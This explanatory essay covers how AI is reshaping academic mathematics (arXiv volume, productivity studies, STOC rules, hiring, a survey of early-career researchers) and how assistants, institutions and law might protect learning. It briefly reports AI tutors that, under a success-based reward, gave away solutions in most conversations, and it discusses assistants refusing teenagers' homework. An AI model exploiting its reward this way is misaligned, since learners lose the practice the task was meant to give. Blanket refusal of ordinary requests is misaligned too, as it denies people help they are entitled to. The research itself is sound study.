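Aougab answers that mathematics is by definition a human practice, but a government could accept that definition and still prefer to pay for machine-made theorems under another name. A better reply is that people need to understand results to notice which ones matter, correct misreadings and decide what to ask next. This argument will weaken if AI becomes better than people at those tasks too. The case for human understanding would then rest mostly on its value to the people who have it, and taxpayers may reasonably disagree about how much of that to fund. Canonne (2026), in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, urges senior computer scientists to work out what society has been paying them for, such as creating knowledge, spreading it or training students.

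Until recently, universities and journals rarely had to choose between rewarding results and rewarding understanding, because a person who proved a hard theorem nearly always understood it. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, borrow the mathematician Terence Tao's description of a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", in which solving problems turns out to have been a proxy for insight. A finished proof, like a correct page of homework, is now weaker evidence of its author's understanding because AI may have produced it.

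### Papers are cheap to write but still costly to check

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, reports Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and its moderators, who are volunteers.

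On 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Avasthi notes that rejected papers count towards the limit. The limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. The rule also treats careful and empty papers alike, so it can reduce the moderators' workload but doesn't help them judge whether an author understands her own work.

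At IOP Publishing, a British physics publisher, editors do most of the extra work created by rising submissions. Its Asia-Pacific director, Yang Pingping, said in a talk reported by China Youth Daily that submissions had risen by 55 percent in three years, while the share fit to send to reviewers had fallen from 63.5 to 44.5 percent. For every 100 papers that used to arrive, 155 now do. Of these, about 69 go to reviewers, up from about 64, and editors turn away about 86, up from about 37. AI is not the only cause, since Yang also mentioned paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers.

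### Measuring whether AI users write more papers

These totals do not show how much more an individual researcher writes because of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues tried to measure this in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025). They ran researchers' abstracts through an AI-text detector, treated the month of each researcher's first flagged abstract as the month that researcher adopted AI, and compared output before and after. They used a form of difference-in-differences, like the one in the Chinese homework study.

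Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption this way creates gains that are not real. Suppose a researcher writes one paper a month on average, with random variation, and a useless detector flags each paper with probability p = 0.2. The chance that it flags at least one of n papers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is 20 percent for one paper and 49 percent for three. The first flagged month is therefore likely to be a busy one.

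The month before it matters more, because researchers use that month as the baseline. It can't contain a flagged paper, or the adoption date would have been earlier, so she tends to have written fewer papers than usual in it. If her output follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events, she writes an average of 1 − p = 0.8 papers in that month. Her average then returns to its usual 1, which is an apparent gain of 25 percent (1/0.8), although she has changed nothing.

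Renault and colleagues rebuilt the original analysis with arXiv data, and output seemed to rise by about 43 percent after adoption. When they replaced the AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", the apparent rise was about 45 percent. It was about 35 percent when they flagged papers at random, and about 12 percent when they used the AI detector on papers from before ChatGPT existed.

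In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the original team accept that the problem is real but argue that it explains only part of the gain. A detector that flags more papers creates a larger false gain, so they compared their detector with flagging papers at random at the same rate. The apparent gain was about 13 percent larger with their detector, and 20 percent larger with a stricter version. Another comparison, which they consider a lower bound, gave about 7 percent.

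Both teams seem to be largely right. AI users probably increased their output more than other researchers, but by much less than 43 percent. Kusumegi and colleagues do not say AI caused the increase, and it may not have. For example, a researcher who wins a large grant might write more papers and also start using ChatGPT. The data end in June 2024, long before AI could prove a publishable theorem by itself, so the effect could be very different now.

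### What a conference can learn from a video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 that partly test whether authors understand their papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. Such authors probably couldn't answer questions after a talk, which would defeat one of the main purposes of a conference.

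Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and at least one author must present a video explaining the paper. STOC's call for papers requires the video to be 20 to 30 minutes long. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose how they use it.

The limit of five papers per author would stop one person from submitting 40 AI-written papers, but the same number could still come from 40 people. The Computational Complexity blog post *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) adds that the limit might hurt students whose adviser is already on five papers. Publishing authors' names discourages people who have a reputation to lose, but it may not discourage an outsider trying to get a first paper accepted. It also removes the protection against bias that STOC introduced in 2023, when it began hiding authors' names from reviewers.

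The video requirement is the most useful of these rules, because at least one author has to spend some time with the paper. A video would have been difficult for the people behind the SODA submission in the previous section, who had never read their paper. According to the blog post, reviewers could easily tell if an author were reading out an AI's script. That may be too optimistic, since an author could rehearse the script until it sounded natural, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask why a lemma is necessary. Another concern in the post is that reviewers might judge non-native speakers of English by their speech. STOC says that the paper remains the main thing under review.

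Even a very good video doesn't show who had the ideas or whether the other authors understand the paper. Reviewers also can't watch every video. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and thought 1,200 to 1,600 were likely for 2027, but its public list of submissions has 1,665. Watching all the videos would take at least 555 hours, and if each paper gets three reviews, the committee's 99 members already have about 50 reviews each to write or delegate. STOC suggests using the videos particularly when reviewers suspect that the authors don't understand an AI-generated paper, so a polished paper that raises no suspicion may be accepted without anyone watching its video.

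Submissions doubled despite the rules, but the rules may still have limited the increase. Without them, submissions might have tripled, as they did at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where they rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

### Hiring people by three papers

Hiring committees have a similar problem. A group of theoretical computer scientists has proposed that these committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and any number of earlier ones. The candidate would choose the three, and the committee would test how thoroughly she understands them, for example through a blackboard talk. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes and recommends the proposal, and asks why it took AI for the field to put quality above quantity.

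The main German and Dutch research funders already judge applicants' records by a few chosen papers, according to Huiberts in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked applicants for three papers, but only one or two of the jobs she applied for did.

A limit of three papers reduces the reward for writing many but doesn't remove it. Suppose one in ten AI-assisted papers is outstanding. A candidate who produces 30 will have about three outstanding papers to show, while one who produces five will more often than not have none. Candidates with long careers also keep an advantage, because their older papers all count.

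Testing understanding helps more, since studying 30 papers is harder than generating them. In a blackboard talk, unlike in the STOC video, the committee can change an assumption and ask what goes wrong. This can reveal that a candidate has only memorised a proof, but it probably can't distinguish someone who discovered a proof from someone who spent a month learning one that an AI discovered. That may not matter much if the department wants people who understand mathematics and can explain it, but it needs other evidence if it wants people who can find new results.

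That evidence is getting harder to find. Fortnow expects candidates to word their AI disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once hiring committees use them, and many recommendation letters already seem to be AI-generated. He suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their own research, but suspects that departments would be uneasy about this.

Others would change what departments look for when hiring. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want hiring to depend more on talks, discussion and collaborative work. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, asks committees to state in this year's job listings which activities they will reward. Such listings would be more useful to a doctoral student planning the next six months than a general promise to value quality.

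### What early-career mathematicians report

Brandenberger and colleagues, three mathematicians at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

The researchers call the survey an informal temperature check, and the 69.9 percent figure is not a good estimate for early-career mathematicians in general. They sent the form to colleagues, who passed it on through email lists and group chats, so nobody knows how many people saw it. Worried people may have been more likely to respond. Most respondents were in the United States, and about 85 percent were graduate students. The survey also didn't measure how far the chance had fallen, so someone who went from 90 to 85 percent counts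 the same as someone who has decided to leave.

Almost everyone answered the survey before OpenAI's release of 6 October. The release may have made people more pessimistic, but the results can't show whether it did.

The written answers are more informative about how AI is changing people's work. Some respondents had become afraid to discuss unfinished projects, because anyone who heard about a problem might have an AI solve it first. One had dropped at least two projects for fear that an AI would solve each problem in one attempt. Another got stuck less often with AI but had missed obvious observations, because it is hard to look for a sixth idea after an AI has suggested five.

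Others described the loss of practice reported among students in earlier sections. One respondent sometimes had AI explain an argument instead of working through it, and found that this made the next one harder to work through alone. But another understood papers much faster because they didn't have to wait for a meeting with an adviser. One was relieved that new results might count for less, and hoped this would end the pressure to publish constantly.

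Of the 181 respondents who answered a question about paying for AI subscriptions, 62 percent covered at least part of the cost themselves. One respondent feared that if hiring criteria stay the same, the job market will become a struggle between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't. Fortnow also asks whether departments are rewarding access to expensive models.

One doctoral student avoided AI, believing that letting it do the thinking at this stage would damage their ability to solve problems. Classmates who used it had more publications, and the student thought some people were not honest about how much they used it. A limit of three papers would help this student only if departments adopted it before the student applied for jobs.

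## Safeguards in assistants, institutions and law

A doctoral student who avoids AI while classmates publish more with it is relying on willpower alone. There are many proposals for how developers, schools and lawmakers could make that choice easier. They are mainly meant to protect learning, autonomy, honesty and fair credit, all of which can conflict with giving people what they ask for.

A student who asks an assistant to solve a problem her teacher set may lose the practice it was meant to give her. A writer who asks for a more persuasive paragraph may get a claim she doesn't believe, and a researcher who asks for a finished paper may get credit for ideas he never had. Both withholding and supplying answers can limit the student's autonomy, because withholding an answer overrides her choice, while always supplying one may leave her less able to work without the assistant.

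### Why training favours the full answer

Developers train assistants partly by rewarding replies that people or other models judge to be good. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) explain why this makes assistants poor teachers. Models first learn from text full of questions followed by answers, and later training often scores one reply at a time. The benefit of asking a student a question may appear only several messages later, so the question receives a lower score than an immediate solution. Liu and colleagues call today's assistants short-term collaborators, unlike a mentor, who sometimes withholds help for the learner's benefit.

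A simple formula shows what this kind of training leaves out. Suppose a developer scored each reply as

score = V + w × L

where V is the value of the reply now, L is how well the user later does without help, and w is the weight on later performance. Training that looks only at the present answer sets w to 0.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. V is the chance that the student finishes today's fence problem correctly, and L is the chance that she solves a similar one alone next week.

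| Reply | V | L | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.75 |
| Hint | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.40 | 2.05 |
| "Try it yourself" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.30 |

The hint is 0.20 worse than the full solution today and 0.25 better next week, so it is the best reply when w is above 0.20/0.25, or 0.8. Refusing to help is never the best reply, because the hint is better both now and later.

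The best reply also depends on who is asking. For a classmate who doesn't know what x stands for, the hint might give a V of 0.30 and an L of 0.35, while a worked solution gives 0.95 and 0.45, so the solution scores higher at every weight. A man who is fencing one garden and never expects to do it again has no use for L, so for him w should be 0.

### Choosing the weight and measuring later performance

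A teacher is usually the best person to set the weight for an assignment, because she knows what it is for. Adults should normally set it for themselves. Developers have to choose a default for users who don't say why they are asking, and they have commercial reasons to set it low. Users may switch to a competitor if they get a question instead of an answer, and they will probably keep paying for a product they can't manage without.

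Later performance is also much harder to observe than a good answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for users' well-being, argues that when the outcomes that matter are delayed, training falls back on immediate signals such as engagement. Comparing users who ask for hints with users who ask for answers would not solve this because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, users choose how to use the AI. A learning platform would have to assign hints and solutions at random, then give both groups a similar problem without AI at least a week later. That is feasible for algebra, but an equivalent test is hard to think of for advice about a difficult colleague.

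Since tests on people are slow, some researchers train AI tutors on simulated students. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) rewarded a tutor based on how often a weaker language model solved a mathematics problem after their conversation. They subtracted an adjustable penalty if other models judged that the tutor had given away the solution or taught badly. With no penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5 percent of conversations, and the simulated student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points. With a penalty of 1.5, it did so in 5.4 percent of conversations, and the success rate rose by 21.2 points.

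The penalty works somewhat like w, but the reward still depended on success on the same problem, with the conversation visible. Macina and colleagues came closer to measuring L by testing the simulated student on a new version of the problem with only its own earlier messages visible. They counted the gain as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 40 to 55 percent correct is 15/60, or 0.25.

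Without added penalties for factual errors and for giving away the solution, the tutor still gave it away in 61 percent of conversations. With those penalties it did so in 31 percent, and the simulated student's gain was almost the same (0.25 compared with 0.23). The simulated student improved about as much by copying as by working the problem out. Real students often learn less by copying, so the simulation leaves out a difference that a good tutor needs to respond to.

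The trained tutor also stopped asking students to work independently, although it asked them to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before. Each training conversation covered a single problem, so it was too short for independent work to show a benefit. Even training that rewards learning can stop a tutor from gradually withdrawing help, as scaffolding requires, if it measures learning over too short a period.

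*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to write only what is predictable and leave the important decisions to the person, a method that does not require measuring the person's later skill. Suppose the assistant may continue as long as the combined probability of its text stays above 60 percent, and the next four pieces of a program have probabilities of 95, 90, 90 and 40 percent. The combined probability is 77 percent after three pieces and 31 percent after four, so the assistant writes three and stops. This could suit an experienced programmer who is tired of typing routine code, but it suits a beginner less well, because she may need to practise the routine parts.

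### Asking for an attempt first

Developers can also change when and how people get help, without retraining the model. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that people must start writing before the AI will write for them. Using four summaries of evidence, 398 people wrote an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week. Some had no AI, and some had an ordinary chatbot from the start. Another group had an assistant that only coached them until their draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. After that, it would write text for them.

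Everyone then judged eight short passages about the same evidence without AI. Half of the passages contained an error.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Own position first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing | 23.3 minutes | 28.0 minutes |
| Time spent judging passages | 22.2 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| Share of the final essay copied from AI | 47% | 27% |
| Reported effort while writing (out of 7) | 4.5 | 5.2 |
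| Errors found and correctly classified | 38% | 44% |

The difference in errors could be due to chance. People's satisfaction with their essays and their sense of control and ownership did not differ significantly either, so the extra effort does not seem to have annoyed them much.

Total time was about 45 minutes in both groups, and Su and colleagues conclude that the rule moved effort earlier without adding to it. That holds only if students have a second task on the same material. A student who only has to hand in an essay would spend about 20 percent longer on it under the rule.

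How much the rule itself contributed is also unclear. Another group started with the same coaching, but each person got the assistant's writing mode at the same time as someone in the first group had, whatever they had written by then. They spent about as long writing and copied about as much AI text as the first group, but were slower at judging the passages. The comparison is weak because the researchers recruited this group separately and about a third of its members finished before getting the writing mode. Still, coaching or delay may explain most of the change in how people wrote. Of the 98 people who met the rule's conditions, only 46 ever used the writing mode.

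Delaying access to AI can also make work worse when time is short. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with enough time wrote better essays if they worked alone before getting AI. They could use it as a final check, and they were less one-sided than people without AI. Under time pressure, people who had AI from the start did best. A fixed ten-minute wait may therefore help a student with a free afternoon but harm the essay of one with half an hour left.

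### Hints, questions and feedback

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three designs that require more thought. The 85 participants, mostly university students, had to understand an academic concept and solve a puzzle about weighing coins. One design broke the task into steps and made people attempt a step before they could open a hint or the solution, and it produced the largest learning gains without a matching rise in frustration.

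People with the standard chatbot learned least, yet they rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5. With a different design, people had to explain each answer back in their own words. They found this harder, but they judged their own understanding most accurately and finished the concept task faster than people with the standard chatbot. Each design had only about 21 participants, and the test came straight afterwards, so a larger study with a delayed test could easily change the ranking.

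An assistant can also keep every answer available while telling people what asking for one means for their learning. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested this with 704 adults in the UK, who practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-problem test without AI. The assistant gave guidance by default and the complete answer on request. After each practice problem, some participants read short feedback on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice next. Some participants also earned points for correct answers, 10 if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

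Among people who practised with AI, those who got feedback asked for the complete answer on about 12 percent of the practice problems, compared with 16 percent for those who did not. On the test, those with feedback solved about 66 percent of the problems, compared with 60 percent for those without. This difference in test scores is borderline, since it was significant in the planned one-sided test (p = 0.030) but the 95 percent confidence interval just includes no effect. A control group that had practised without AI solved 65 percent, so feedback may prevent a loss, but there is no sign that it makes AI practice better than ordinary practice.

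Feedback did not seem to make practice more tiring. People who got feedback without the points rated their mental effort at 7.2 out of 9, compared with 7.6 for people who had the assistant but neither feedback nor points.

The points did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores. They mainly discouraged people from using the assistant at all, even though asking for guidance carried no penalty. A school that gives marks for avoiding AI might also discourage students from using it, which would prevent some good questions as well as copying.

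Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, proposes that AI tools should not give a conclusion. A doctor would name the disease she suspects, and the AI would then set out the evidence for and against it, leaving the diagnosis to her. People who form an opinion first seem to follow less advice, good or bad, so such a tool could lower accuracy when the AI is much better at diagnosis than the doctor. Koon offers the idea as a design principle, not a tested method.

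### Developers' principles and study modes

The large developers say they want their models to support learning, but they give different accounts of when a model should withhold help. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 for its own models, gives the example of a mathematics tutor. If the company that runs the tutor tells the model to give only hints, the model should do so even when a student demands the solution.

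Anthropic's principle lets the user set the weight in the formula, while OpenAI's example lets the business that deploys the model set it. Anthropic's version is more respectful of adults, but the model has to guess what a person would endorse, often from a single message. OpenAI's is easier to follow, but it doesn't protect a pupil who uses the ordinary app at home.

Google relies more on a separate product mode, Guided Learning, which was tested in Sierra Leone. On 3 November, Phillips (2026) announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* that Google was bringing the mode to Google Classroom and Search and changing the controls it offers schools. The Classroom version is for schools worldwide, while the Search version is a pilot in selected American schools (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). Google is also tightening pupils' default access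 to its AI.

ChatGPT's Study Mode and Claude's Learning Mode work much like Guided Learning, using guiding questions and supporting the learner's own reasoning. Instructions alone can substantially change how a model teaches. In simulated lessons run by Macina and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8's score for avoiding too much help rose from 0.67 out of 1 with plain instructions to 0.97 with instructions that spelled out the grading criteria. Its score for rigour rose from 0.48 to 0.92. Telling a model the criteria inflates its scores, but the increase suggests that the ordinary assistant gives too much help mainly because nobody has instructed it not to.

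A study mode has little effect on a student who doesn't turn it on. TechRadar's *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave* welcomes a stronger measure, a ChatGPT feature that refuses to do teenagers' homework. This moves the decision from the pupil to the developer, who has to recognise both teenagers and homework. Homework is hard to recognise because a pupil and a gardener can ask the same question about how much fencing a garden needs.

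### Scoring assistants on users' agency

Researchers have built benchmarks to measure how assistants behave, because developers' statements are hard to compare with what their models do. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores assistants on six behaviours, including encouraging learning, asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. It found low to moderate support for users' agency overall, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding attempts to change the user's values. More capable models did not consistently do better, so developers probably can't count on general progress to improve support for users' agency.

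A newer benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), also gave models relatively low scores on users' agency and thinking. No model passed the criterion that tests whether a model intrudes on planning the user should do, though the paper warns that the criterion or its grading may partly explain this result. The benchmark tested models through developers' programming interfaces, which do not offer study modes, so the scores describe assistants without those modes.

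Both benchmarks grade replies without measuring their effect on users. An assistant could score well for encouraging learning by adding a paragraph of advice that users skip. Language models also wrote the test questions for *HumanAgencyBench* and graded the answers, so the scores partly reflect one model's standard of good support. A more convincing benchmark would test whether higher-scoring models leave real users better able to work alone.

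### Risks of thinking with a partner

An assistant that takes part in someone's reasoning over months can put more at risk than that person's skills. Oktar, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships*, sort the risks by whether they arise in one conversation, in one person over time, or across society. At each level they separate flaws in the AI from problems in how people use it.

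| Level | Flaws in the AI | Problems in its use |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Its reasoning is too generic, so a doctor considers diseases that are common worldwide but rare locally | After a misdiagnosis, nobody can say whether the doctor or the AI was responsible |
| One person over time | It nudges a policymaker towards policies that benefit its developer | A doctor gets worse at forming her own hypotheses |
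| Society | An outage disrupts central banks that depend on it | Officials who use the same model produce similar policies that ignore local needs |

The framework is useful because a fix for one risk may do nothing about another, or make it worse. An assistant that gives only hints may help a doctor maintain her skills, but it could still steer her towards its developer's products. Oktar and colleagues also suggest keeping detailed records of who contributed which idea, to help settle questions of credit and blame. But these records would expose a professional's half-formed thoughts to an employer, and the researchers acknowledge that good evaluation may reduce privacy. They add that guarding against uniform thinking could become a way of controlling thought.

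In *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in education in which students who offload their thinking to AI make less effort, trust it too much, lose confidence and so offload more. They propose an AI that withholds immediate answers, prompts students to recall what they know, and asks questions. They also want developers to measure what AI helps people learn to do, as well as what it can produce.

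The paper illustrates its argument with an analysis of 49 essays by International Baccalaureate students at three schools in Switzerland. In 39, students linked reliance on AI to thinking less, and 26 described at least one way in which AI could support thinking. The essays show that these teenagers understand the concern, though students writing for school may also know which opinion sounds mature. The essays cannot show that the proposed cycle exists, and they contain only weak evidence for its last link, from emotional strain back to offloading.

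Neither paper tests its proposals, but other researchers have tested measures that resemble some of them.

| Proposal | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Withhold answers and ask questions | Promising in Eleftheriou and colleagues' small study, mixed in trials of AI tutors |
| Show users how much thinking they hand over | Fewer requests for answers and perhaps better test scores in Maier and colleagues' experiment |
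| Restrict AI at some stages of a task | More time spent writing in Su and colleagues' experiment, which did not test later writing |
| Check people's skills regularly with and without AI | A proposal only |
| Practise thinking alone, and keep places for people to think together | A proposal only |
| Encourage competition so that people use different models | A proposal only |

Regular skill checks are worth trying first, because they would provide the measure of later performance that the other safeguards need. A hospital could have its doctors read a few scans without AI every six months and see whether their accuracy changes.

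### Public guidance and the EU's AI Act

Public bodies have mostly given advice. UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI recommends a minimum age of 13 for independent use and advises against using the tools where they would deprive learners of chances to reason for themselves, experiment or talk with other people. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* warns that a student can do a task better with a general-purpose chatbot and learn nothing from it. Both documents identify the problem that the experiments found, but neither binds schools or developers.

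The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, treats four uses of AI in education as high-risk: deciding who gets admitted, evaluating what students have learned, judging what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating during tests. Companies that supply such systems will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027.

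The high-risk rules in the EU AI Act protect students mainly from unfair decisions. They clearly cover a program that wrongly rejects an applicant or accuses a student of cheating. They generally do not cover a chatbot that does a student's homework, because it makes no decisions about her education. An AI tutor that evaluates her answers and uses the results to choose her next exercise may well count as high-risk, because the Act covers evaluation that steers learning. A company could therefore face more legal duties for offering such a tutor than for offering a chatbot that gives students the answers.

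These duties also don't require anyone to find out whether users can still do a task without the AI. They don't cover when an assistant should offer a hint, or who deserves credit for work that a person and an AI did together. Schools and journals have to settle these questions through their own rules on assessment and authorship.

It is probably too early for a law requiring AI assistants to give hints. The best-tested measures have small or uncertain effects, and a law would be hard to change if later trials gave different results. It would be easier to defend a law requiring companies that sell AI to schools to publish pupils' results on tests taken without the AI, including some taken weeks later. Schools could then compare products by what pupils learn rather than by their practice scores.

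### Adults who want to delegate

Some people will find these safeguards paternalistic. An adult who wants a letter written has no obligation to become a better letter writer, and an assistant that asks what she has tried so far wastes her time. This objection is right for most such requests, and the assistant should give her later performance as much or as little weight as she wants.

An assistant can respect a user's choice to ask for answers and still tell her how that affects her learning. The Turkish pupils who learned less with a chatbot did not notice, and people cannot consider an effect they don't know about. Maier and colleagues gave participants this information through feedback, and participants could still get any answer they asked for.

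Defaults are a harder case, because developers cannot avoid choosing one. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the assistant offered guidance first, and 39 percent of the people who had it without feedback or the points scheme asked for a complete answer at least once. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, one word was enough to get the solution, and most people used the assistant mainly for answers. The experiments differ in other ways, but a small extra step plausibly changes what people do. It also means that an adult who just wants the answer has to send one more message. That seems reasonable in a learning app but irritating in an assistant that people also use for recipes and invoices.

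Adults can also choose limits for themselves. Someone learning to program might tell her assistant on Monday to give her only hints, then demand the finished code at midnight on Thursday. Either response would go against one of her requests. A reasonable compromise is to remind her of Monday's instruction and let her cancel it. Children are different because schools and parents already decide much of what they practise.

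People also have a weaker claim to delegate freely when others bear the consequences. If an endoscopist becomes worse at finding growths without AI, her patients are at risk whenever the system fails. A hospital that makes her practise without it is protecting her patients, so the requirement isn't paternalistic. She should preferably practise on recorded cases, because she might miss a growth if she trains on a live patient.
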